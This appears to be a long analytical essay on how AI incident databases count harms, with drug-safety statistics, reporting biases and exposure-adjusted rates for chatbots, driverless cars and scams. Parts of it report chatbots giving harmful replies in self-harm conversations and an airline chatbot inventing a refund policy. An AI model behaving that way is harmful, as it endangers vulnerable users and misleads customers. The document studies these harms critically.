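Dividing the observed count N by E works badly when E is tiny. If E is 0.03, a single report gives a ratio of 33. Analysts therefore often use the information component, which adds a half to both numbers before taking a logarithm:

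IC = log₂((N + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

An IC of 0 means that the reports are as frequent as expected, and each additional point means a doubling. The added half pulls the ratio towards 1, as teaching slides from Uppsala University explain, and so protects against chance findings when E is near zero. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The pull is strong when both numbers are small and negligible when they're large. Analysts then ask whether the lower end of the 95% interval is above 0. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs, gives an approximate formula for that lower end:

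IC − 3.3 × (N + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (N + 0.5)^(−3/2)

Fusaroli and colleagues give counts for autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which doesn't cause autism. These counts show what the method can and can't do. The ratios and ICs below come from applying the two formulas to them.

| Period | Reports (N) | Expected (E) | N / E | Ratio after shrinkage | IC | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
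| Up to 1998 | 1 | 0.03 | 33 | 2.8 | 1.5 | −2.3 |
| 1999 | 42 | 0.4 | 105 | 47 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

For the single early report, shrinkage works as it should. It reduces the ratio from 33 to 2.8, and the lower end of the interval is far below 0, so there is no alarm. The 1999 data produce a strong but false alarm. Reports had surged because of publicity around a fraudulent paper that claimed a link. Shrinkage and intervals account for chance, but they can't detect whether people have become more likely to report something, and more data alone won't fix that.

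An editor of an AI incident database could use the same calculation. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 entries involve cloned voices and 25 involve hospitals. The expected number with both is 40 × 25 / 1,000, or 1. If the editor finds 3, the IC is 1.2, but the lower end of its interval is −0.8, so the threefold excess is too uncertain to report yet. Last year's count shouldn't be used as E when it is only 1 or 2, because the formula treats E as known and a count that small depends mostly on chance.

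Many drug-safety analysts also require a minimum number of reports, most often three or five, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. These minimums are far lower than the one the NCHS uses for death rates. They can be lower because the statistics are only a first screen, and experts read the reports behind an alarm before anyone acts on it.

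Fusaroli and colleagues concede that shrinkage and intervals may still hide weaker real signals, and one of their examples shows that reports about other drugs can hide a signal too. The antidepressant venlafaxine was linked with a dangerous breakdown of muscle tissue, but the database showed no excess until 2010. Statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, had produced so many reports of the same reaction that they inflated the expected count for every other drug. With the statin reports removed, the excess was visible in 2003, from 14 reports against an expected 6. A large number of reports about one notorious AI tool could hide a problem with a lesser-known one in the same way.

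In 2009 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden identified a signal that the asthma drug montelukast might cause abnormal sensitivity to sunlight, although there was never an excess of reports. It had only 16 reports, but their details were better evidence than their number. The reports came from eight countries, and 15 of them named montelukast as the only suspect. In four patients the reaction went away when they stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it came back when they started again.

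## What incident databases record and miss

The people and programs that decide which events enter a database can change a count much more than chance is likely to. Statisticians can calculate how much a small count is likely to vary by chance, but they have no such formula for the effect of these decisions.

### From news story to entry

Anyone can submit a news story to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a web form. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or doesn't qualify. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found between 1 and 58 reports attached to each incident. The number of reports is a weak measure of how much attention an incident got. One prolific submitter described stopping the search for more articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

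The OECD's monitor starts from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day in many languages and groups those about the same happening into "events". According to the OECD, about 1,000 AI-related events a day then go through these steps:

1. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
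2. The models label each article separately. If most of the articles get a different label from the event, the event's label changes.
3. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles.
4. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD monitor's software keeps adding articles to an entry for four days. It is likely to record later articles as a separate event, so a scam that returns to the news when the case reaches court may count twice. The software can also create two entries from stories about the same event published on the same day. On 4 December 2026 it added two entries about a fall in the price of bitcoin, which followed fears that AI might break bitcoin's encryption.

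Entries also differ greatly in the scale of the harm they cover. In the AIID, one entry covers a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Two others cover two Florida households that were each sent an AI-made picture of their missing dog and asked to pay a vet's fee. In the OECD monitor, one entry from December 2026 covers AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year, and another covers a single South Korean student who cheated in exams.

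Many OECD entries don't describe harm. Of 17 entries from 4 and 5 December 2026, the models labelled 11 as hazards. These included warnings about AI from Bill Gates and from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Such warnings may belong in a monitor of hazards, but anyone who quotes the monitor's overall total as a number of harms is counting the warnings too.

### The counts and their revisions

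The AIID's 55% rise, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The annual total stayed under 100 until 2022. The previous edition also gave 233 for 2024, a 56.4% rise from the year before, which implies 149 incidents in 2023. For the OECD monitor, the 2026 report gives a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month.

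None of these totals is final. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the AIID series, notes that the counts change even for past years. The changes can be large. At least 37 of the 148 incidents that AIID editors added between May and July 2026 were from 2025, and at least ten more were from earlier years, including one from 2020.

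Adding those 37 to the published total for 2025 gives 399. Comparing 399 with the original 233 for 2024 would give a rise of 71% instead of 55%. The AI Index seems to avoid this error by comparing first-published totals, which allows about the same time for each year's incidents to be added. That's sensible, but readers who download the latest data will get different growth rates from those in the report.

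The numbers editors give to new incidents show how the database has grown since. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists the incidents added from August to October 2025. Atherton's February 2026 roundup covers the next three months, and a newspaper soon turned it into a headline. Atherton's August 2026 roundup covers May to July. By mid-November, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed Incident 1828.

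| Period | New entries | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 (derived) | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 (derived) | 60 |

The pace rose by nearly 80% in about a year. From February to mid-November 2026, the editors added 467 entries, well over the AI Index's total for all of 2025. That figure counts additions to the database, not incidents that happened in 2026, so the two numbers aren't comparable as annual totals.

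The OECD's counts move less smoothly. Its monitor held about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, about 18,100 by 4 October, about 18,935 by 10 November and about 19,660 by 5 December. That works out at 58 new entries a day in late September, then 23 a day, then 29. A burst of news could explain the September figure, but so could the OECD's relabelling of entries from before November 2024 with its current method. The totals alone can't show which.

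### A test against compulsory reports

Most AI harms have no complete count to compare with a database. Collisions involving autonomous vehicles being tested in California are an exception. Any company that tests these vehicles on the state's public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, even if no journalist covers it.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared monthly counts of these reports with the AIID's monthly counts of incidents involving autonomous vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised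 the correlation only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months produced a statistically significant correlation.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first from the AIID data and then from the DMV data. The labels matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

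A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so anyone who used the AIID to identify the phase of California's collisions would have done little better than guessing.

However, the two series don't cover the same vehicles or places. The AIID series includes incidents in other states, and Tesla crashes in which a human driver was supposed to be supervising. One entry concerns allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which isn't a collision. When Abraham and colleagues later read the cases by hand, they excluded the Tesla incidents and concentrated on California, but the correlation seems to come from the unfiltered series. They also give the length of the comparison as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months.

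Small counts limit the correlation too. Suppose California averaged ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the AIID steadily recorded a random 7% of them. These numbers are invented but roughly the right size. The expected correlation between the AIID and DMV series would be only about 0.4, because a monthly count of 0, 1 or 2 is mostly luck. With 74 months of data, the 95% interval around the actual correlation of 0.123 runs from about −0.1 to 0.34. The actual correlation is therefore lower than a steady sample should produce, but the shortfall is much smaller than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

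The phase labels were similarly limited, because the two sets could have matched in at most 46% of months. Abraham and colleagues gave the label "no evidenced occurrence" to the 54% of months in which the AIID had no incidents. The DMV data had at least one collision every month, so none of its months could get that label.

Their clearest example of the difference is Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average number of autonomous-vehicle incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Chance could easily explain that increase, and other companies were still driving, but the AIID series doesn't show the biggest change in California's robotaxi traffic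 in those years.

### What changes the chance of being recorded

A harm enters the AIID only if a journalist covers it, someone submits the story and an editor accepts it. Its reporting propensity is the product of the probabilities of these steps, so modest changes at each step multiply. If the share of harms that journalists cover rises from 5% to 10%, and the share of covered harms that reach the database rises from 20% to 30%, the propensity rises from 1% to 3%, and recorded incidents triple even if the number of harms stays the same.

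Media attention is the most obvious influence on how many incidents get recorded. Abraham and colleagues modelled 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025 and used Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of public interest. When searches were one standard deviation higher, the expected number of recorded incidents was 88% higher, after allowing for the trend over time and the availability of deepfake software. The estimate is very uncertain (p = 0.12). It also can't show whether public interest led to more recorded incidents or the reverse, because a month with more deepfake incidents would make more people search for the word.

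A few people submit most of the incidents in the AIID. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that the top seven submitters accounted for more than 70% of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. One of the seven was "anonymous", which may cover many people. Daniel Atherton, the editor who writes the roundups, had submitted 23%. If one of these people changes jobs or becomes interested in a new subject, the mix of incidents in the database can change too.

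In 2026, reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through older stories. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton grouped 25 of the 148 entries under political influence, and 14 of those are from Kosovo. Without the search, the group would have had 11 entries. Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, but also pointed out that the search preserved cases the international press had barely noticed. The search made the archive more complete, but it also made the number of entries less reliable for tracking change over time.

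Kosovo also shows how much the AIID normally misses in languages other than English. Richards and colleagues found that the database's reports came almost exclusively from English-language media. In Agarwal and Nene's data, the newspapers and websites that supplied the most reports were all British or American, with The Guardian first. The OECD's multilingual software has wider coverage, so its database is more likely to include a deepfake scam in Hungary or Vietnam. If the AIID added more entries because it covered more languages, the increase would look the same as an increase in harm.

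Some harms take longer to be reported than others. The average time between an autonomous-vehicle incident and its report was 170 days, according to Abraham and colleagues. For deepfake incidents since 2021 it was 17 days, and half were reported within about a day. A count made in January for the year just ended will therefore miss more car incidents than deepfakes, and will overstate deepfakes' share of the total until the late reports arrive. Deepfake reporting has also become faster, since the delay before 2019 was often several years.

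Definitions differ between databases and can change within one. Near harms count as incidents in the AIID but not under the OECD's definition. AIAAIC, a third database, also includes controversies. On one day in 2024, it had 905 entries and the AIID had 657. The OECD replaced its method in November 2024. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the older method, which included a score for how negative the first five sentences of an article sounded. Comparisons across that date mix two methods until the OECD has relabelled all the older records.

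### Growth by type of harm

The total also combines categories that rose with categories that fell. The eightfold rise from 2022 to 2025 that Booth reported was in malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation. In 2025, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell, while reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots, including delusions, rose. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined, although those three were previously among the most common.

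Discrimination reports may have fallen because companies fixed some biased systems, or because journalists moved on to deepfakes. Richards and colleagues note that the press favours surprising or controversial stories, and a tenth story about a biased hiring tool is neither. A harm can therefore disappear from the database because it has become common. Atherton expressed a similar concern to Booth, that present harms could become "part of the background noise".

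The categories are uncertain. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech, a research group, and his colleagues used a language model to sort the incidents, and they hadn't fully validated it when Booth's article was published. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers. Some incidents are hard for anyone to categorize. A fake video of a politician might count as malicious use if someone made it to deceive voters, and as misinformation if nobody knows why it was made. If the model became slightly more likely to label unclear cases as malicious, malicious use would rise and misinformation would fall, which is what happened in 2025. Such a change couldn't fully explain an eightfold rise, but it might fully explain the fall in misinformation.

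*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which rises for some, falls for others and fluctuates for the rest. Using shares removes the effect of a general rise in AI news, but shares have to add up to 100%. If cyberattacks take up more of the coverage, other themes must lose share, even if the number of harms in every theme is growing.

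### A tag that changed meaning

Compulsory reports can also mislead. US law requires online companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports tagged as involving generative AI rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The roughly 15-fold increase from 2024 to 2025 does not by itself show that criminals made 15 times as much of this material with AI.

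Most of the increase came from Amazon's scans of data it had collected to train AI models. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that these scans accounted for the vast majority of the 2025 reports. Amazon was looking for known abuse images that were already in circulation. The tag meant that a report was related to generative AI, but people took it to mean that AI had made the image.

The headline figures don't show whether reports of other kinds rose or fell, because "the vast majority" doesn't specify what share came from training data. If the total was exactly a million and 90% came from training data, there were 100,000 other reports, about 50% more than in 2024. If the share was 95%, there were 50,000, or 25% fewer than in 2024. Both comparisons assume that none of the 2024 reports came from scans of training data.

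The Amazon reports still matter because they concern real images of abuse, and removing such images from training data is worthwhile. But the number of reports reflects how thoroughly a company searched its data, and a more thorough search will produce more reports even if the internet contains no more abuse than before.

### Does a stable bias cancel out?

People who use these databases reasonably argue that the counts are at least a lower bound, and that the growth rate is correct as long as the share of incidents that gets reported stays the same.

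The lower bound is only approximate. AIID entries are alleged harms, and editors often put "reportedly" or "purportedly" in the titles. Some allegations will turn out to be false, and the OECD's software creates duplicates. Still, Booth reported Atherton's view that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those stories reach the AIID. For common harms such as scams, the missing cases surely far outnumber the false and duplicate ones.

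The argument about growth depends on the reporting propensity in the two years:

recorded multiple = true multiple × (later propensity / earlier propensity)

Incidents recorded in the AIID grew by a factor of 1.55 from 2024 to 2025. If the propensity to record harms rose by a quarter, actual harms grew by a factor of 1.24. If it fell by a quarter, they grew by a factor of 2.07. A change of a quarter is not extreme, since one editor's search more than doubled the count in one category in 2026.

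The size of the AIID offers a rough check on whether its editors' habits stayed the same. The database grew from 657 incidents in May 2024 to 962 in March 2025, or about 30 a month, and then to 1,200 by mid-October 2025, or about 33 a month. The editors were therefore adding incidents only about 11% faster in the later period, although the annual total rose by 55%. Both figures can be right if the editors spent more of 2024 on older cases and more of 2025 on current ones, in which case part of the 55% comes from that shift. It's also possible that the editors were at full capacity in 2025 and missed more incidents than before, which would make the 55% too low.

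A survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey doesn't depend on press coverage. Stanford HAI reports that 8% of organisations had AI incidents in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These results don't show a uniform rise of 55%, but the survey covers what goes wrong inside companies, not scams against the public, so it can't confirm or refute the AIID's trend.

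The bias has therefore probably changed from year to year, and its direction may differ between harms. Coverage probably grows while a harm is new and shrinks once it is familiar, so the databases may overstate a harm's early growth and understate its later growth. Baselines are also smallest, and percentage increases largest, in the early phase.

The databases are more useful for their case detail. Abraham and colleagues read the AIID's reports on driverless cars in California and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its withdrawal after October 2023. The withdrawal was not visible in the monthly counts, but the articles described it plainly. The test was a little easy because Abraham and colleagues already knew the industry's history. Someone tracking a newer harm, such as voice-clone fraud, would have to recognise the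 turning points without knowing what happened next.

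## Separating more harm from more use

A count of incidents can also rise because people use a technology more. If a million more people start talking to a chatbot, some of them will have harmful conversations even if the chatbot is no worse than before. The count therefore depends on three factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting propensity

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as conversations held or miles driven. Harm per exposure is the number of harmful events divided by that amount.

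Because the factors multiply, their multiples do too. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5 |
| Harmful conversations per million | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 |

Recorded incidents rose 500%, harmful conversations rose 200%, and harm per conversation fell 40%. Another chatbot's recorded incidents could also rise from 2 to 12 if it had one and a half times as many conversations and four times the harm per conversation, with no change in reporting. An incident database shows only the product of conversations, harm per conversation and reporting, so the two chatbots would look the same in it.

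The formula is true by definition and doesn't explain why a factor changed. The factors can also affect each other. A popular chatbot attracts more journalists, which raises reporting propensity. If cautious adults join after troubled teenagers, harm per conversation falls even though the software hasn't improved.

### From a question to a trajectory

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these factors with public data. An analyst starts by writing a "monitoring question" with four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For chatbots and self-harm, the subject is conversations between US users and AI systems over a calendar year, which is the timeframe. The opportunity for harm is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is a conversation in which the AI encourages either or fails to discourage it.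 Someone worried about teenagers could choose a different subject and might well get a different answer.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available for each:

1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as a census and a survey.
3. A plausible range from experts.
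4. Abstention, if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom or the experts can't agree.

Incident databases normally give only a minimum estimate of harm, so the analyst also uses other sources to estimate the total. If those sources don't have reporting problems of their own, the comparison between harm and use doesn't depend on how likely harms are to be reported. The analyst can be no more confident in the result than in the weaker of the two estimates.

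Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure shows whether each use has become more or less dangerous. Together, the two trends give one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating: keep watching, because safeguards could fail | Escalating: act urgently and look for causes |
| Exposure falls | Receding: continue what works | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

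If the evidence can't establish both trends, the result is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding because it shows where data are missing.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example covers 2024 and 2025, when the number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Both entries from 2024 are about individual suicides, but only six of the 12 from 2025 are about individual people. Of the other six, three are about safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies, and three are general accounts, including one of an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

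A language model also estimated how many harms each entry covered. Its total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, with almost all of the 2025 total coming from two of the general accounts. The same database therefore shows a threefold rise in individual cases, a sixfold rise in entries, or at least a 5,000-fold rise in estimated harms, depending on what is counted. Under the method's rules, a database yields no trend if either year has fewer than three full matches, so none of these increases should count as a trend.

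Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimates from other sources. They used ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic to estimate that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to every chatbot and estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

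The estimated share of harmful replies is based on OpenAI's tests of successive models. These tests suggested that ChatGPT gave an undesired response in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
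| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

By these estimates, harmful conversations rose by two thirds while the danger of each relevant conversation fell by 44%. The trajectory is "mitigating".

To allow for errors, Mengesha and colleagues gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning the 95% interval runs from half the estimate to double it. They gave exposure a factor of 1.5, and both factors are rough judgements. They then drew random values for all four estimates many times and classified each draw. The reported weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

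Under the stated assumptions, harm per exposure fell in about 82% of draws, rose in about 14%, and showed practically no change in the rest. The method subtracts the second share from the first, assigns only the difference of about 68% to the trajectories as weight, and treats the rest as unclassifiable. The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, and if the assumptions were right, the chance that conversations became safer would be higher than that.

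### How much rests on one company's tests

The calculation's assumptions are its weak point. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's test results, so dividing harm by exposure gives the test results back. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 is a change in the average of one company's test scores, weighted by the number of users each month, and not in measured harm to people.

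Errors in the user numbers hardly affect the ratio of harm to exposure. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time, so counting users probably understates the growth in conversations. But correcting this would raise harm and exposure together.

Errors in the test results matter much more. OpenAI warned that it had deliberately made such tests difficult and that their error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The 60% is therefore probably too high for ordinary conversations, and so is the estimate of millions of harmful conversations calculated from it. If the tests exaggerated every model's failures equally, the trend would still be right. But OpenAI built its newer mental-health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model usually does better on the cases its predecessor failed,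 partly through regression to the mean. If OpenAI chose the self-harm cases in a similar way, the tests overstate the improvement.

Some of the improvement is probably real, though the figures supporting it also come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of suicide-related responses that followed the rules rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%.

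The results may also not apply to other chatbots. By May 2026, Google hadn't published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations. The best-known suicide cases mostly involve teenagers, and many teenagers use companion apps designed to be engaging and agreeable. The largest, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. If its failure rate stayed the same, its harmful conversations rose by about 60%.

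The unit of exposure is also a problem, because the method counts a chat of three messages and a chat of thousands as one conversation each. Some of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. OpenAI wrote in a later post that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

Finally, comparing whole years hides changes within them. The estimates imply about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, with 34 million users and a 60% failure rate, and about the same number in December 2025, with 243 million users and an 8% failure rate. If the number of users grew steadily in 2025, the monthly number of harmful conversations would have peaked at roughly 650,000 that July. So the same inputs support both the claim that harm rose by two thirds and the claim that it is back where it started. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge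 that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

### Driverless cars per million miles

A mile is a much clearer unit of use than a conversation. Companies in the United States must report certain driverless-car crashes to the federal road safety agency. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, mostly of property damage. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crash reports rose by 90%, but the number per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

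The mileage for 2025 is less certain than the number of reports. Waymo's published milestones suggest that its cars had driven about 170 million miles by the end of that year. To estimate the total for all companies, Mengesha and colleagues divided Waymo's mileage by its share of the industry, which they calculated by averaging its share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using crash reports to estimate miles assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other companies' cars, which is part of what a crash rate is supposed to measure.

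The rate still declines despite this problem. With a share of 49%, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles, and with 68% it would be about 7.5, both below the earlier rate of 9.4.

Abraham and colleagues also report a decline, but on much weaker evidence. They took 39 incidents from the AI Incident Database, whose monthly counts barely track California's compulsory collision reports, and divided them by 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in the state from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate averaged 1.67 incidents per million miles and fell by 0.023 per month. They take this to suggest that the number of incidents is due to growth in driving rather than growing danger.

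The p-value for the decline is 0.274. If the underlying rate had no trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. The 95% interval for the monthly change is roughly −0.065 to +0.019, so the data are also compatible with a rising rate. The incidents also come from several states while the miles come only from California, so when companies expand elsewhere, this calculation adds their incidents but not their miles.

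The choice of numerator matters even more when comparing driverless cars with human drivers. Abraham and colleagues mention a rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but advise caution in comparing it with their rate of 1.67 for driverless cars. If the numerator came from the federal reports, driverless cars would look worse than human drivers instead of slightly better. Neither comparison is fair, because journalists, police forces and the federal agency record different kinds of events.

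### An index for AI in general

AI as a whole has no standard measure of use equivalent to the mile. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to construct one in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI risks being insurable, did the calculation.

Its incident index averages four series: generative-AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. The disclosures include moderation actions, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (small units of text or other data) that AI models process, and companies' spending on model access, which has double weight. Both indices start at 1 in 2023.

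By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3. Incidents had grown by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%.

The company repeated the calculation without each series and without each pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception used only the company disclosures for incidents, and these have little data for 2023. This is good evidence that no single series produces the result, but it can't show that the series measure the right things. Trout and colleagues themselves call the construct validity of their incident index weak, and they list many biases:

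- **News reports:** Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting far outweighs growing media attention, in which case the index overstates the improvement.
- **Company disclosures:** The figures rise with spending on detection, and they include harms that the company prevented. Both inflate the incident index, so the true improvement could be larger.
- **Lawsuits:** The number of suits depends on lawyers and legal theories as well as on harm.
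- **Tokens:** Reasoning models can use far more tokens for slightly better answers, and Google's total includes AI in ordinary searches. Both inflate usage.

Data cleaning matters too. The company left out one bulk removal of shared ChatGPT links because it made up over 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. Leaving it out was reasonable because the removal followed a change in OpenAI's policy.

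The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and its daily messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%, compared with an average fall of 56% a year in the general index. Better detection may be hiding some of OpenAI's improvement, but the 80% figure looks too fragile to use as an estimate of how much safer AI has become. It rests on only three annual data points and supports the more modest conclusion that usage grew faster than visible incidents.

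The index also weights every incident in a series equally. Trout and colleagues warn that the worst losses are growing, from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. If incidents per use fall by 80% but the average loss per incident grows more than fivefold, the expected loss per use rises.

### Why misuse is harder to measure

Ordinary use leaves records, but criminals don't disclose how many people they target, and few people report failed attacks. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake investment scams, they couldn't classify either.

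For cyberattacks, they asked how many large financial firms suffered data breaches after attacks that used AI. They used annual reports from Verizon, an American telecoms company that collects breach data from investigators, insurers and police. Between the two reporting years, confirmed breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In each year, about 70% of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size, so the fall at large firms may be due to gaps in the records.

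Exposure was even harder to estimate. Breaches made up 87% of the incidents recorded at large financial firms in the first year and 96% in the second. These shares are probably so high because firms deal with failed attacks themselves and Verizon's sources never hear of them, rather than because defences almost never work. None of the sources separated breaches that involved AI from the rest, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector involved AI.

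The scam data have a similar gap. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints (6%) mentioned AI, but there is no earlier figure to compare because the FBI's report first included a section on AI that year. However, about 85% of all the 2025 complaints involved a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-made media. Victims often don't know what was fake, so the share that involved deepfakes could be between 6% and 85% or outside that range.

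Nobody counts how many deepfake scams reach people. Mengesha and colleagues found only growth figures from security companies, such as a 300% increase in face-swap attacks over two years. They thought exposure had probably grown faster than harm, which would mean people are getting better at spotting these scams, but they declined to classify the trend. That decision seems right, since the available percentages measure different things and don't show how many Americans saw an investment scam.

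### Substitutes for counting attempts

One possible substitute is the number of people whom scammers could reach. About 249 million American adults use the internet, a number that has barely changed since 2023. Dividing harm by a nearly constant number leaves its growth rate almost unchanged. The result shows the average risk per person, but not whether scammers are trying more often or succeeding more often.

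Abraham and colleagues measured exposure to deepfakes by the availability of tools. They added up the stars users had given eight major deepfake projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months because old tools become obsolete.

Stars show interest in a tool, but not how often anyone uses it or for what. The count can include thousands of students who have never made a video and leave out a fraudster who has made thousands. It also leaves out commercial apps. Abraham and colleagues found a lasting shift to a higher level of deepfake incidents whether they halved the weights every 6, 12 or 24 months, so the shift doesn't depend on how quickly tools go out of date. This comparison doesn't test whether stars track misuse.

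The exposure index was also rescaled to run from 10 to 100, so measured exposure could grow at most tenfold between 2017 and 2025, even if the original index grew a hundredfold. This limit can make harm per unit of exposure appear to rise when it actually fell.

In the latest data, from February to September 2025, the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the series. After adjustment for stars and media attention, however, the risk was close to its historical average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less dangerous relative to the tools available or whether the stars had simply grown faster than the incidents. Their data can't show which explanation is right, so the adjusted figure is poor evidence that the problem is under control.

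Even with a perfect count of attempts, the trajectory depends on whether harm is measured per attempt or per resident. Suppose scammers make four times as many attempts and twice as many people lose money, while the population stays the same. Harm per attempt has halved, so the trajectory is "mitigating" with attempts as the exposure, but harm per resident has doubled, so it is "escalating" with residents as the exposure. The drop in harm per attempt suggests that people or filters are stopping a larger share of scams, while harm per resident describes the danger that residents face.

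### Victims suffer totals

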